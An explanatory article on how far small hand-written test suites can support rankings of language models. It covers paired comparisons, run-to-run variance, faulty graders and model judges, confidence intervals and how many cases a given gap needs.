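# Ranking language models with small hand-written test suites

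## What a small test suite is and how it is used to rank models

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as answers, code, summaries or commands for other software. Developers, researchers and ordinary users want to know which of the many available models is best for some purpose. The standard way to find out is to use a benchmark, a set of tasks with known answers or checkable results on which testers score many models in the same way. Well-known benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of tasks, but many people also write their own small test suites of twenty or thirty tasks, or perhaps a hundred. They run every model they are considering on all the tasks and rank the models by the share each got right. They then conclude that the top model is better at coding or reasoning, though a few dozen tasks may not be enough to support that conclusion.

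### The parts of a suite

A *test case*, or *case*, is a task for a model together with a rule that decides whether the answer passes. The programmer Simon Willison quotes one from a 2025 mathematics competition: find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. A model passes if it gives the correct answer, 70. A *suite* is a fixed set of cases on which a tester compares several models. A model's *pass rate* is the fraction of the suite's cases that it passes, with each case counting equally unless the tester says otherwise.

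A *run* is one attempt by one model at one case. The same model may pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a case a "task" and a run a "trial". It recommends several trials of each task because outputs vary.

The *grader* is whatever decides pass or fail. It can be a program that compares strings or runs the code a model wrote, which is fast and cheap but may reject a right answer in an unexpected form. A language model can also grade free-form answers against a rubric, but its grades vary and someone has to check them against human grades. Human experts are the standard for judging the other graders, but they are slow and expensive. Willison's tool for small suites, smevals (July 2026), keeps runs separate from grades, so a tester who finds a mistake in a grader can regrade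 the old answers without paying for new ones.

### Who uses small suites, and why

Small test suites often start as informal testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people who use AI tools, and 82% said they had tested models with their own prompts or tasks. Most often they tried something from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. The respondents were volunteers from social media and almost all technical, so the figure is a poor guide to users in general. In the same survey, 86% said they had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Informal tests become a suite when someone writes the prompts down, adds a rule for passing and keeps the set for the next model.

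Programmers who write their own test suites tend to complain that public benchmarks test the wrong things for them. The blogger ezyang (2025) criticizes the three coding benchmarks in Google's headline table for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One draws on programming contests, one on teaching exercises, and the third consists of bug fixes to existing code, which leaves out most of what people want from a model. Carlini (2024), in *My benchmark for large language models*, assembled nearly 100 tests from past conversations with models.

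Teams that build products on top of models also keep test suites. Anthropic's engineers advise them to start with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures rather than wait until they have hundreds. They argue that early changes to a product tend to have large effects, which a few cases are enough to show. This argument applies to one product before and after a change, and does not by itself extend to comparing two leading models that may be nearly equal. In practice the same suite is used for both, since the engineers also recommend suites as the quick way to evaluate a newly released model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a developer who must pick the best of 40 combinations of 8 models and 5 prompts using 30 cases, weigh the cost, and justify the choice in a written report.

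Money is the main limit on the size of researchers' test suites. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, observe that many models now get nearly everything right on the big, easy benchmarks, and that the specialised replacements need experts to write and label them. One set of 510 annotated contracts cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 a document. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions, according to *MathArena* (2025). As a result, the replacements are smaller. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions, and LiveBench, whose maintainers keep updating its questions, has about 55 examples per task. Even a large benchmark yields small samples when its results are split by topic. FrontierMath has around 300 advanced problems in 23 categories, some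 with fewer than three problems.

LangChain's *Benchmarking Agent Tool Use* (2023) describes an example of a hand-written suite. LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, found few good tests of whether a model can use external tools, so it wrote four and ran seven models on them. One of the four has 20 questions about three small tables of users, places and foods, with 17 tools for looking things up. To answer whether Alice is likely to need an umbrella, a model has to find Alice's record, get the location from it, and request the weather there. A language model then grades the final answer against a reference. GPT-4 missed one question. In a suite of 20, each question changes a model's score by five percentage points. The exact number of questions is uncertain, because LangChain's *Getting Started* lists the set with 21 examples.

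The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a small suite that was written for strong high-school students and only later used to test language models. It consists of two 15-question papers a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading easy. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard combines the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025 and runs each model eight times. In April 2026 it ranked 96 entries. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 98.13%, and two models tied for second with 96.88%, a gap of 1.25 points, or three quarters of one question. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the top scores have almost no room to improve.

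A tester always ranks a model with particular settings. Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice on the same leaderboard, scoring 95.42% when it works through the problem at length before answering and 76.88% when it does not. Anthropic points out that when a model acts as an agent, the test also evaluates the surrounding software that gives it tools and results.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester wants to know which of two models, A and B, reasons better. The tester writes 30 cases, labels 10 of them easy, 12 medium and 8 hard, and runs each model once on every case.

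| Difficulty label | Cases | A passes | B passes | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 12 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 30 | 21 (70%) | 18 (60%) | 15 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

A leads by ten percentage points. The right-hand columns show where the lead comes from. On 21 of the 30 cases the two models have the same result, either both passing or both failing, and those cases add equally to both totals. The other nine are *discordant cases*, i.e. cases that one model passes and the other fails. They alone determine the gap:

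difference in pass rate = (cases only A passes − cases only B passes) ÷ all cases = (6 − 3) ÷ 30 = 10 percentage points.

A *paired comparison* compares two models case by case in this way, using the same suite for both. It needs each model's result on every case, because different sets of results can give the same totals. For example, A and B would also total 21 and 18 if A passed everything B passed plus three more, but there would then be three discordant cases instead of nine. Bowyer and colleagues favour pairing because whatever makes a question easy or hard usually affects both models, and much of that shared effect cancels out in the comparison.

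In this example, A's lead comes entirely from the hard cases. B leads 18 to 16 on the 22 easy and medium ones. Four of the five hard cases that only A passes are variants of a single puzzle, with the names and numbers changed.

### Three claims about the same result

Someone who looks at the table and concludes that A did better might mean any of three things.

The most modest claim a ranking can support is that model A scored higher than model B on these cases. If the scores were recorded correctly, this follows from comparing them. Some people need only this claim. For example, a firm that uses a model only for thirty fixed jobs can test it on those jobs, and the result doesn't need to apply to any others.

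A bolder claim is that *A would score higher on other cases of the same kind*. Here the 30 cases are a sample, and the claim is about cases the tester could have written but did not. The claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the kind, such as logic puzzles or any short problem with a checkable answer. Testers who write small suites can easily leave this out.

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the broader set of similar questions. The score from one set of runs only estimates benchmark accuracy. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because it must also account for which questions happened to be included. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy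 but not in generalized accuracy.

The strongest claim is that *A is more capable*, which here means that it reasons better. A capability is supposed to show up across many kinds of task, including ones that look nothing like the suite. A might solve puzzles of this form more often than B, however many the tester wrote, and still be worse at finding the flaw in a legal argument. It would then be true that *A would score higher on other cases of the same kind*, but false or at least unproved that *A is more capable*.

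*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses validity theory, which scholars of testing developed to determine when a score justifies a conclusion about a trait that can't be observed directly. On that account, inferring a capability from a score requires everything that generalising to new cases requires, plus two more things. The first is a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to other capabilities, with some reason to find the theory plausible. The second is that the test cases include samples of the measurable behaviour that the theory ties to the capability.

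In ordinary talk, people blur the three claims. Tom Gally ran 30 prompts for drawings ("an octopus operating a pipe organ") on nine models, and Willison wrote that the collection gives a good overall indication of "which models are the best at SVG art", SVG being a format for images written as code. Willison was inferring a capability from a set of drawings. That is a fairly small inference, because the capability is narrow and the prompts are direct examples of it. Inferring from 30 puzzles that a model "reasons better" is a much larger one.

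### The argument in six premises

Concluding that model A is more capable than model B because it passed more cases requires six additional premises.

1. *The recorded results can be trusted.* A recorded pass means that the model solved the case, a recorded fail means that it did not, and a fresh set of runs would give much the same record.
2. *There are enough cases.* A lead of three cases in thirty is more than chance would often produce between two equally good models.
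3. *Counting all cases equally makes sense although they differ in difficulty.* The hard case that only A passes and the easy case that only B passes each move the total by one, and that is a reasonable way to add them up.
4. *The choice of cases favoured no model.* The tester did not, knowingly or otherwise, write or keep cases that happened to suit A.
5. *The lead does not rest on a few cases.* A would stay ahead if the tester dropped or replaced a handful of them, such as the variants of the one puzzle.
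6. *The suite stands for the capability.* Success on these cases, and on others of their kind, goes with reasoning well in general.

The claim that A scored higher on these cases depends on premise 1. Extending it to other cases of the same kind requires premises 2, 4 and 5, and extending it from there to the capability requires premise 6. Premise 3 instead concerns what "scored higher" should mean. A tester who gave hard cases more or less weight could rank the models differently using the same results.

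Premises 2 and 5 sound alike, but one can fail while the other holds. A suite of a thousand cases may have enough data, yet a model's whole lead could come from one cluster of near-duplicates. If a suite has thirty unrelated cases, the lead may be spread evenly across them and still be too small to distinguish from luck.

If any premise is false, the 30 cases don't support the conclusion that A reasons better than B, though it may still be true.

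## Whether a recorded pass or fail can be trusted

A recorded pass or fail can be unreliable for two reasons. A model may pass a case by luck and fail it on another run, or the grader may pass a wrong answer or fail a right one. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct the grader's errors.

### Why the same model passes and then fails

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Each pick affects the probabilities of the tokens that follow, so a single different pick near the start can lead to a different plan and answer.

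A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Computers round off long sums, and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. That order can change with the other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

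Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects in which hidden tests check a model's repair. They ran three models in two sets of agent software, ten times at each of two temperatures. A model's scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not reduce the variation. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. For one model, temperature 0 also cut the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a tester who chooses it for stability may make the model perform worse.

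The newest models are steadier on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting passed 94.2% of questions at least once in four attempts and 87.8% on all four, so its result varied between attempts on about 6% of the questions. Models are still inconsistent on harder tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 programming tasks five times each. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest average, earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks but all five times on only 9, so whether a single run recorded full marks on the other 38 would have depended on luck.

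*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) is closer in size to a hand-written suite, with 31 tasks in operating particle-physics software. It repeated the whole suite five times for ten models, and the result changed between pass and fail at least once for 49 of 280 model-task pairs. The paper concludes that its results cannot rank models only one or two passes apart.

### How much repeated runs can help

Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of passing each case, which differs from case to case, and a tester runs each of *n* cases *K* times. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a standard result to split the variance of the pass rate into two parts:

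variance of the pass rate = (1/n) × (b + w/K)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical distance between one measurement and the long-run average. Here *b* is the variance of *p* from case to case, and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single run on a case. If the model always passes some cases and always fails the others, *w* is zero and repeating runs adds nothing. If the model passes many cases only about half the time, *w* is large. Adding runs per case reduces only the contribution of *w* to the variance, while adding cases reduces the contributions of both *b* and *w*.

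Take a model that averages 70% on 30 cases, as A did. Suppose it always passes 18 of them, never passes 6, and passes the remaining 6 half the time. Then *w* = 6 × 0.25 ÷ 30 = 0.05. The two parts must add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so *b* = 0.16. The standard deviations, in percentage points, are:

| Cases | Runs per case | From repeated runs | From differences between cases | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
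| 30 | 1 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

The variances add, so the combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares. Running sixty cases once each estimates the model's performance on other cases more precisely than running thirty cases a hundred times each.

These invented numbers are close to what Zhou and colleagues measured. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, and on average a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. They used a low temperature, 0.3, and expect repeats to help more at higher temperatures or on suites with more problems of medium difficulty. They also warn against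 treating the 495 runs per model as independent results, which made the intervals for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should have been. By the same reasoning, running thirty cases five times does not give 150 independent results.

Only the variation between runs matters for the modest claim that A does better on these 30 cases. Suppose A and B were equally good on this suite and each had six toss-up cases. With one run per case, one of them would lead by three or more cases about 15% of the time. With five runs per case, an average lead that large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. Five runs would therefore make the evidence for the first premise much stronger, even though they barely change the combined column of the table.

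Averaging can also help more in comparing two models than in scoring one. A paired comparison already cancels much of the variation between cases, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that most of what remains is variation between runs, which averaging removes. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that averaging lowers the smallest significant gap between a typical pair of models from 8 points to between 2 and 4, if the tester uses a paired test. Averaging would help less in comparing A and B, because their results on the hard cases differ so much.

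### Repeated runs on thirty competition problems

A model's score on a small suite can vary widely from run to run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models on the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, using 20 different seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

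The upper figure of 15 points is hard to reconcile with the formula above. If the 30 results in a run are independent, the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points, the value for 30 fair coin flips. Either the results within a run were correlated, or the 15 measures a wider spread than a standard deviation, such as the gap between the best and worst runs. Even 5 points is equivalent to one and a half problems. Several published training methods had claimed gains that fell within the range of scores the original model reached with different seeds.

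Larger models had this problem too. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of about 4 to 6 points over 50 runs per model on the 2025 problems. OpenAI's o3-mini scored from 70% to 100%. Many reports at the time gave the average of five runs, but two such averages for the same model could differ by 5 to 10 points.

Averaging over many more runs makes scores more stable. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports averages over 32 runs on the 2024 problems, each measured three times with different seeds. The standard deviation of those averages was 0.7 to 1.2 points, about what one would expect, since a single-run deviation of 5 points divided by the square root of 32 is 0.9. The paper treats gaps of a point or less as noise. Each score on the Vals AI leaderboard described earlier averages eight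 runs, but variation between runs could still give the 1.25-point gap between the top two entries a standard deviation of up to 1.0 point.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, on their benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new case takes more resources than about 3.5 runs, as a hand-written case usually does. Averaging over runs makes the estimate more precise only for the cases in the suite. For Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged 67.3% over five runs, Vrdoljak and colleagues give a margin of ±1.9 points for variation between runs and ±4.7 for the choice of tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.6 points lower, a difference they do not consider statistically significant.

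Repeating a test on one machine also can't show the effect of anything that stays the same from run to run. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters, its AIME score varied by up to 8 points.

### Graders that accept wrong answers or reject right ones

Averaging a hundred runs makes a score more precise, but it doesn't correct errors in the answer key, which recur on every run. Some of the best evidence on how much such errors affect a ranking comes from SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, the programmers who originally fixed each problem wrote the hidden tests to confirm their own fix. Such tests can be too weak to catch a wrong repair, or so specific that they reject a correct repair done another way.

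In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for weak tests by having language models write extra tests for the code around each repair, invent plausible wrong repairs that passed, and then write tests to catch those. In one task, the program has to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 repairs that left out the conversion passed. Across the top 30 entries on the leaderboard, the stronger tests rejected about one in five of the repairs that had passed (2,184 of 11,041).

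The new tests lowered scores by different amounts, and all 30 entries changed rank. The top four had been within 2.0 points of one another, but their losses ranged from 12.0 to 16.6 points. The leader fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Models wrote the new tests, so some of the rejected repairs may have been right, although Yu and colleagues did loosen tests that rejected equivalent solutions.

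In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for tests that can fail a correct repair because they require something the task description doesn't mention. For example, one task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but the hidden test requires the program to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the description. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the descriptions and tests of all 500 tasks, and both flagged the same 117 as having such tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed repairs passed. If all the repairs that newly passed were correct, 28 of the top 30 entries would change rank, by up to ten places.

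Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound, with good reason, since a looser test also lets in more wrong repairs. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, 29% of the failed repairs then passed. The same model had also helped to decide which tests were faulty. Even so, the forced changes would have gained each entry only 2 to 6 tasks, against 33 to 60 for the tests that both judges had flagged, so careless loosening is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The two studies correct scores in opposite directions, and a leaderboard corrected for both faults might match neither study's.

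The format of a question, as well as its answer key, can affect whether a model passes. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) made small changes to MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and compared the ranking of 11 models before and after in *When Benchmarks are Targets*. They shuffled the answer choices, replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, always put the right answer in the same position, or changed how they read off the model's choice. Some models moved by up to eight places. Shuffling the choices alone, on three subjects, moved one model from third to ninth. These were 2023 models, most of them small, so the results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in current models. But a tester who repeats a suite in only one format would not detect this kind of effect.

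### Model judges

A language model that grades answers is usually called a judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that repeated verdicts differed 13.6% of the time at temperature 1. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 16.2% of a judge's verdicts changed at temperature 0.

This kind of variation averages out. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), ten reruns of the main judge over roughly 500 to 800 prompts never changed which models beat the baseline or which model came first. On 30 cases, this noise would be four to five times as large. Rerunning the judge is probably not the best use of a budget, though, because in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), new answers from the model moved scores 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as rejudging the same answers.

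Disagreement between different judges is harder to remove. A judge that is strict with every model does no harm to a ranking. The harm comes when one judge rates a particular model's answers higher than other judges do, perhaps because of their style. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analyzed 350,000 judgments and separated this effect from the others. Leaving out smaller terms, the error in comparing models is:

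error variance = (model-by-case variance ÷ number of cases) + (model-by-judge variance ÷ number of judges)

Adding cases does not correct a judge's consistent bias. If a judge scores model A's style 0.3 points too high on the first case, it will do the same on the thousandth. With a single judge, adding cases therefore raises the reliability of the scores only up to a limit. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the models, and researchers conventionally ask for 0.8. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, Anand put the limit at 0.60 for a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and at 0.798 for six current judges. On three other sets of questions, the limit for the six current judges was above 0.8.

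The limit applies when a judge scores each answer separately. When Anand instead asked judges which of two answers was better, the figure rose to 0.986, so one judge was enough. However, the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so a tester has to show each pair in both orders. Adding judges also corrects only for disagreement between them, so if they all make the same mistake, the grade will still be wrong.

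### Two wrong grades in the example

What two wrongly graded cases do to A's three-case lead in the invented suite depends on which results were wrong.

| What was wrong on the two cases | A's true total | B's true total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 18 | A leads by 3 |
| A's passes were wrong, B's results were right | 19 | 18 | A leads by 1 |
| A's passes were wrong on both, and B's fail was wrong on one | 19 | 19 | Tie |
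| A's passes and B's fails were all wrong | 19 | 20 | B leads by 1 |
| A's fails and B's passes were all wrong | 23 | 16 | A leads by 7 |

When models A and B are compared, misgrading one model's answer changes the difference in their scores by one case. A wrong answer key can change it by two, because A's wrong answer passes and B's right answer fails. If A leads by fewer than four cases in a suite of 30, correcting two such keys puts B ahead. If the grader makes the same mistake about both models, the difference doesn't change.

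Two bad cases in 30 is an error rate of about 7%, which is not high compared with that of SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks people had already screened. Errors may also come in groups, since a tester who misunderstood the puzzle behind four of the hard cases would probably have written four wrong answer keys.

The tester could quickly reread both models' answers to the nine cases where their results differ. This would expose any error that had created a false difference, but not errors that hid a real one. If both models were recorded as passing a case but only B's answer was right, A's lead should be one smaller, and the tester would discover this only by reading the answers to the other 21 cases too.

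## How large a difference a few dozen cases can detect

Even if every pass and fail in the invented suite is correct and repeatable, A's lead of 21 cases to 18 could be luck, because a different 30 cases of the same kind would have given different totals. The second premise, that chance would not often produce a three-case lead between two equally good models, is false for these results. When two equally good models differ on nine cases, one leads by three or more about half the time.

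### The margin of error on one pass rate

Suppose a model would pass a share *p* of all the cases of some kind, and a tester draws *n* of them at random. Each case adds 1 to the total with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so a single result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent results add up, and dividing the total by *n* divides its variance by *n*². The pass rate therefore has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one:

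standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a score of 70% on 30 cases, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points, as in the earlier table for one run per case. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

The usual next step is to compute a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that would capture the true pass rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook method takes the measured pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 54% to 86% for A. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve.

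This method is unreliable on small suites because it substitutes the measured pass rate for the unknown *p*. If a model passes all 30 cases, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 30 passes don't prove that the model never fails. If it passes 27, 28 or 29, the interval extends above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in published results from another of LangChain's tool-use tests, which has 20 questions in which a model must spell out strings of letters by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the normal intervals had no width, and others ran outside the range from 0 to 100%. The same happened with models' first attempts at 15 problems from the 2025 AIME.

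To find out how often such intervals miss the true pass rate, they drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100% and simulated test suites for each. They generated 200 suites per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases), or 80,000 suites in all. Even with 100 cases, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

Arawjo ran similar simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free program for analyzing small test suites. Some simulations used invented pass rates, and others drew small random samples from real benchmark results. The table shows how often intervals labelled 95% contained the true value.

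| Cases | Normal, invented data | Wilson, invented data | Normal, real data | Wilson, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% | 85% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The invented data are a harsh test because seven of the twelve pass rates were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, where the normal method is weakest. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the suite's own results thousands of times, did about as badly. If a model passes all thirty cases, every resample also contains thirty passes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Both papers advise against using the bootstrap for small suites.

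The *Wilson interval* performs much better, and both papers recommend it. Instead of fixing the standard error at the measured pass rate, it collects every true rate that would put the measured rate within 1.96 of that true rate's own standard errors. Solving for the two ends, with *z* = 1.96 and *m* for the measured pass rate, gives:

centre = (*m* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

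A's interval is centred on 67.7% with a half-width of 15.6 points, so it runs from 52% to 83%. B's runs from 42% to 75%. A model that passed all 30 cases would get an interval of 89% to 100%, which is far more believable than the single point of 100% that the normal method gives. The choice of method hardly matters for A and B because their scores are well away from 0% and 100%.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

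The suite cannot separate A from B. Their intervals overlap from 52% to 75%, but overlap is a bad way to judge whether two models differ. Arawjo lists reading overlapping error bars by eye among the common practices that fail to show which model is best.

Requiring that two models' confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test, even when the models were tested on separate suites. Two 95% normal intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 times the *sum* of their standard errors, which is 34 points for scores like A's and B's. But the two errors are unlikely to be at their worst in opposite directions at once. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 12.2 points, so a gap of 1.96 times that, about 24 points, would be enough to tell the models apart.

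The overlap also takes no account of the fact that both models took the same cases. A paired comparison does, by giving each case a difference of +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise. Let *g* be the average of these differences, which is the gap in pass rates, and *d* the share of discordant cases. The squared difference is 1 on every discordant case and 0 elsewhere, so its average is *d*, and the variance of a single difference is *d* − *g*². This gives:

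standard error of the gap = √((*d* − *g*²) ÷ *n*)

With *d* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1, the standard error is 9.8 points instead of 12.2. The reduction depends on the models tending to pass and fail the same cases. If each tended to pass the cases the other failed, pairing would raise the standard error above 12.2 points.

Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is unlikely to be luck. Suppose B in the example had passed only 15 cases, and A had passed those 15 plus six more. B's interval would be 33% to 67%, which still overlaps A's between 52% and 67%. But the models would have differed on six cases, and A would have passed all six. Luck alone would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time, which is the chance of six coin tosses all landing on the same side.

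### The exact paired test

The coin-toss reasoning is a standard method called *McNemar's exact test*. It uses only the nine discordant cases, which A won 6 to 3. If A and B are equally good at this kind of case, each discordant case is equally likely to favour either model.

Nine tosses can land in 2⁹ = 512 ways. A wins exactly six tosses in 84 of them, seven in 36, eight in 9 and all nine in 1, so A wins at least six in 130. A tester with no prior reason to favour A would have found a 6–3 result for B just as impressive, so the count doubles to 260. The *p-value*, the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good models, is 260/512, or about 0.51. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

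With nine discordant cases, A would have needed to win 8 to 1 (p = 0.04), since 7 to 2 gives p = 0.18. If two models differ on only five cases, even winning all five gives p = 0.06, so the smallest lead that can be significant is six cases to none. On a 30-case suite run once, a lead of less than 20 percentage points can therefore never be significant under the exact test.

A p-value of 0.51 does not show that the models are equal. The statisticians Bonett and Price proposed a good interval for the gap, which adds one imaginary case to each of the two discordant counts before applying the paired formula. For A and B, the interval runs from 11 points in B's favour to 29 points in A's, so the suite rules out very little.

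Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about this kind of interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad assumption about both models' true pass rates and how correlated their results are, then weights each possibility by how well it explains the results. Only this kind of method achieved its stated coverage in their paired simulations. However, they drew the simulated models from the same distribution that the method assumes, which makes correct average coverage almost automatic. When they tested cases where the assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal ones.

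The Bonett-Price interval did better on the very lopsided pairs of models in Arawjo's simulations. Its lowest coverage in any simulated setting was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and it ran about eighty times as fast. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 cases. For a suite of 30 cases, the choice between them matters little, since average coverage was 98.3% for Bonett-Price and 98.0% for the Bayesian method.

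Arawjo's simulations also show that the exact test is stricter than it needs to be. With few discordant cases, only a few p-values are possible, and the largest one under 0.05 is usually well under it. With 30 cases, the test wrongly reported a difference 0.7% of the time, when 5% was permitted. Arawjo therefore prefers a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false alarm rate was still only 1.5%, and across all the simulations it detected real differences 33% of the time, against 28% for the exact test. For A and B, mid-p gives 0.34, which is still far above 0.05.

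### How many cases a given gap needs

Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of finding a real gap significant at the 5% level. The measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. It varies around the true gap, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true gap therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Substituting the paired standard error and solving for *n* gives:

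cases needed = 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) ÷ *g*²

If 30% of cases are discordant, as in the example, detecting a true gap of 10 points takes about 230 cases, and detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 930.

| Discordant cases | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap | 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31 | 150 | 620 | 3,900 |
| 30% | 51 | 230 | 930 | 5,900 |
| 40% | 71 | 310 | 1,250 | 7,800 |

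The smallest entries underestimate the number of cases needed, because the formula uses the normal approximation. For a 20-point gap with 20% of cases discordant, the exact test needs 39 cases rather than 31. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Even the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are far too few to detect a two-point gap at any of these discordance rates, and the leading entries on its leaderboard are often that close.

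A tester who only wants to pick the better model may find this standard too strict. The next table gives the calculated probability that the better model scores higher by any margin, and the probability that its lead is significant by the exact test, for a suite of 30 independent cases with 30% discordant on average.

| True gap | Better model ahead | Tie | Worse model ahead | Better model significantly ahead |
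|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 63% | 12% | 25% | 3% |
| 10 points | 80% | 8% | 12% | 9% |
| 20 points | 98% | 1% | 1% | 40% |

A suite of thirty cases will usually rank the better of two models first if the gap between them is ten points, though the result will almost never prove that the model is better. The ranking is still reliable enough for many decisions, such as which of two equally priced models to try for a week. If the gap is five points, the worse model scores higher in a quarter of thirty-case suites.

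The table assumes a known gap, but a tester has only the scores and wants to know how likely it is that A is really better. A Bayesian method can estimate this probability directly, which Bowyer and colleagues count among its advantages. Their simplest version ignores the pairing and treats every true pass rate as equally likely beforehand. For 21 passes against 18, it gives about a 79% chance that A's true rate is higher.

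The chance that A is better also depends on what the tester believed before the test. Someone who compares leading models may expect most true gaps to be small, say with a standard deviation of 5 points around zero. Combining that expectation with the measured gap of 10 ± 9.8 points lowers the chance that A is better to about 68%, and the best estimate of its true lead to about 2 points. Bowyer and colleagues avoid using such expectations because testers rarely have reliable information to base them on. But when the models are close rivals, it is right to lower the estimates, because most of a large lead on a small suite is likely to be luck.

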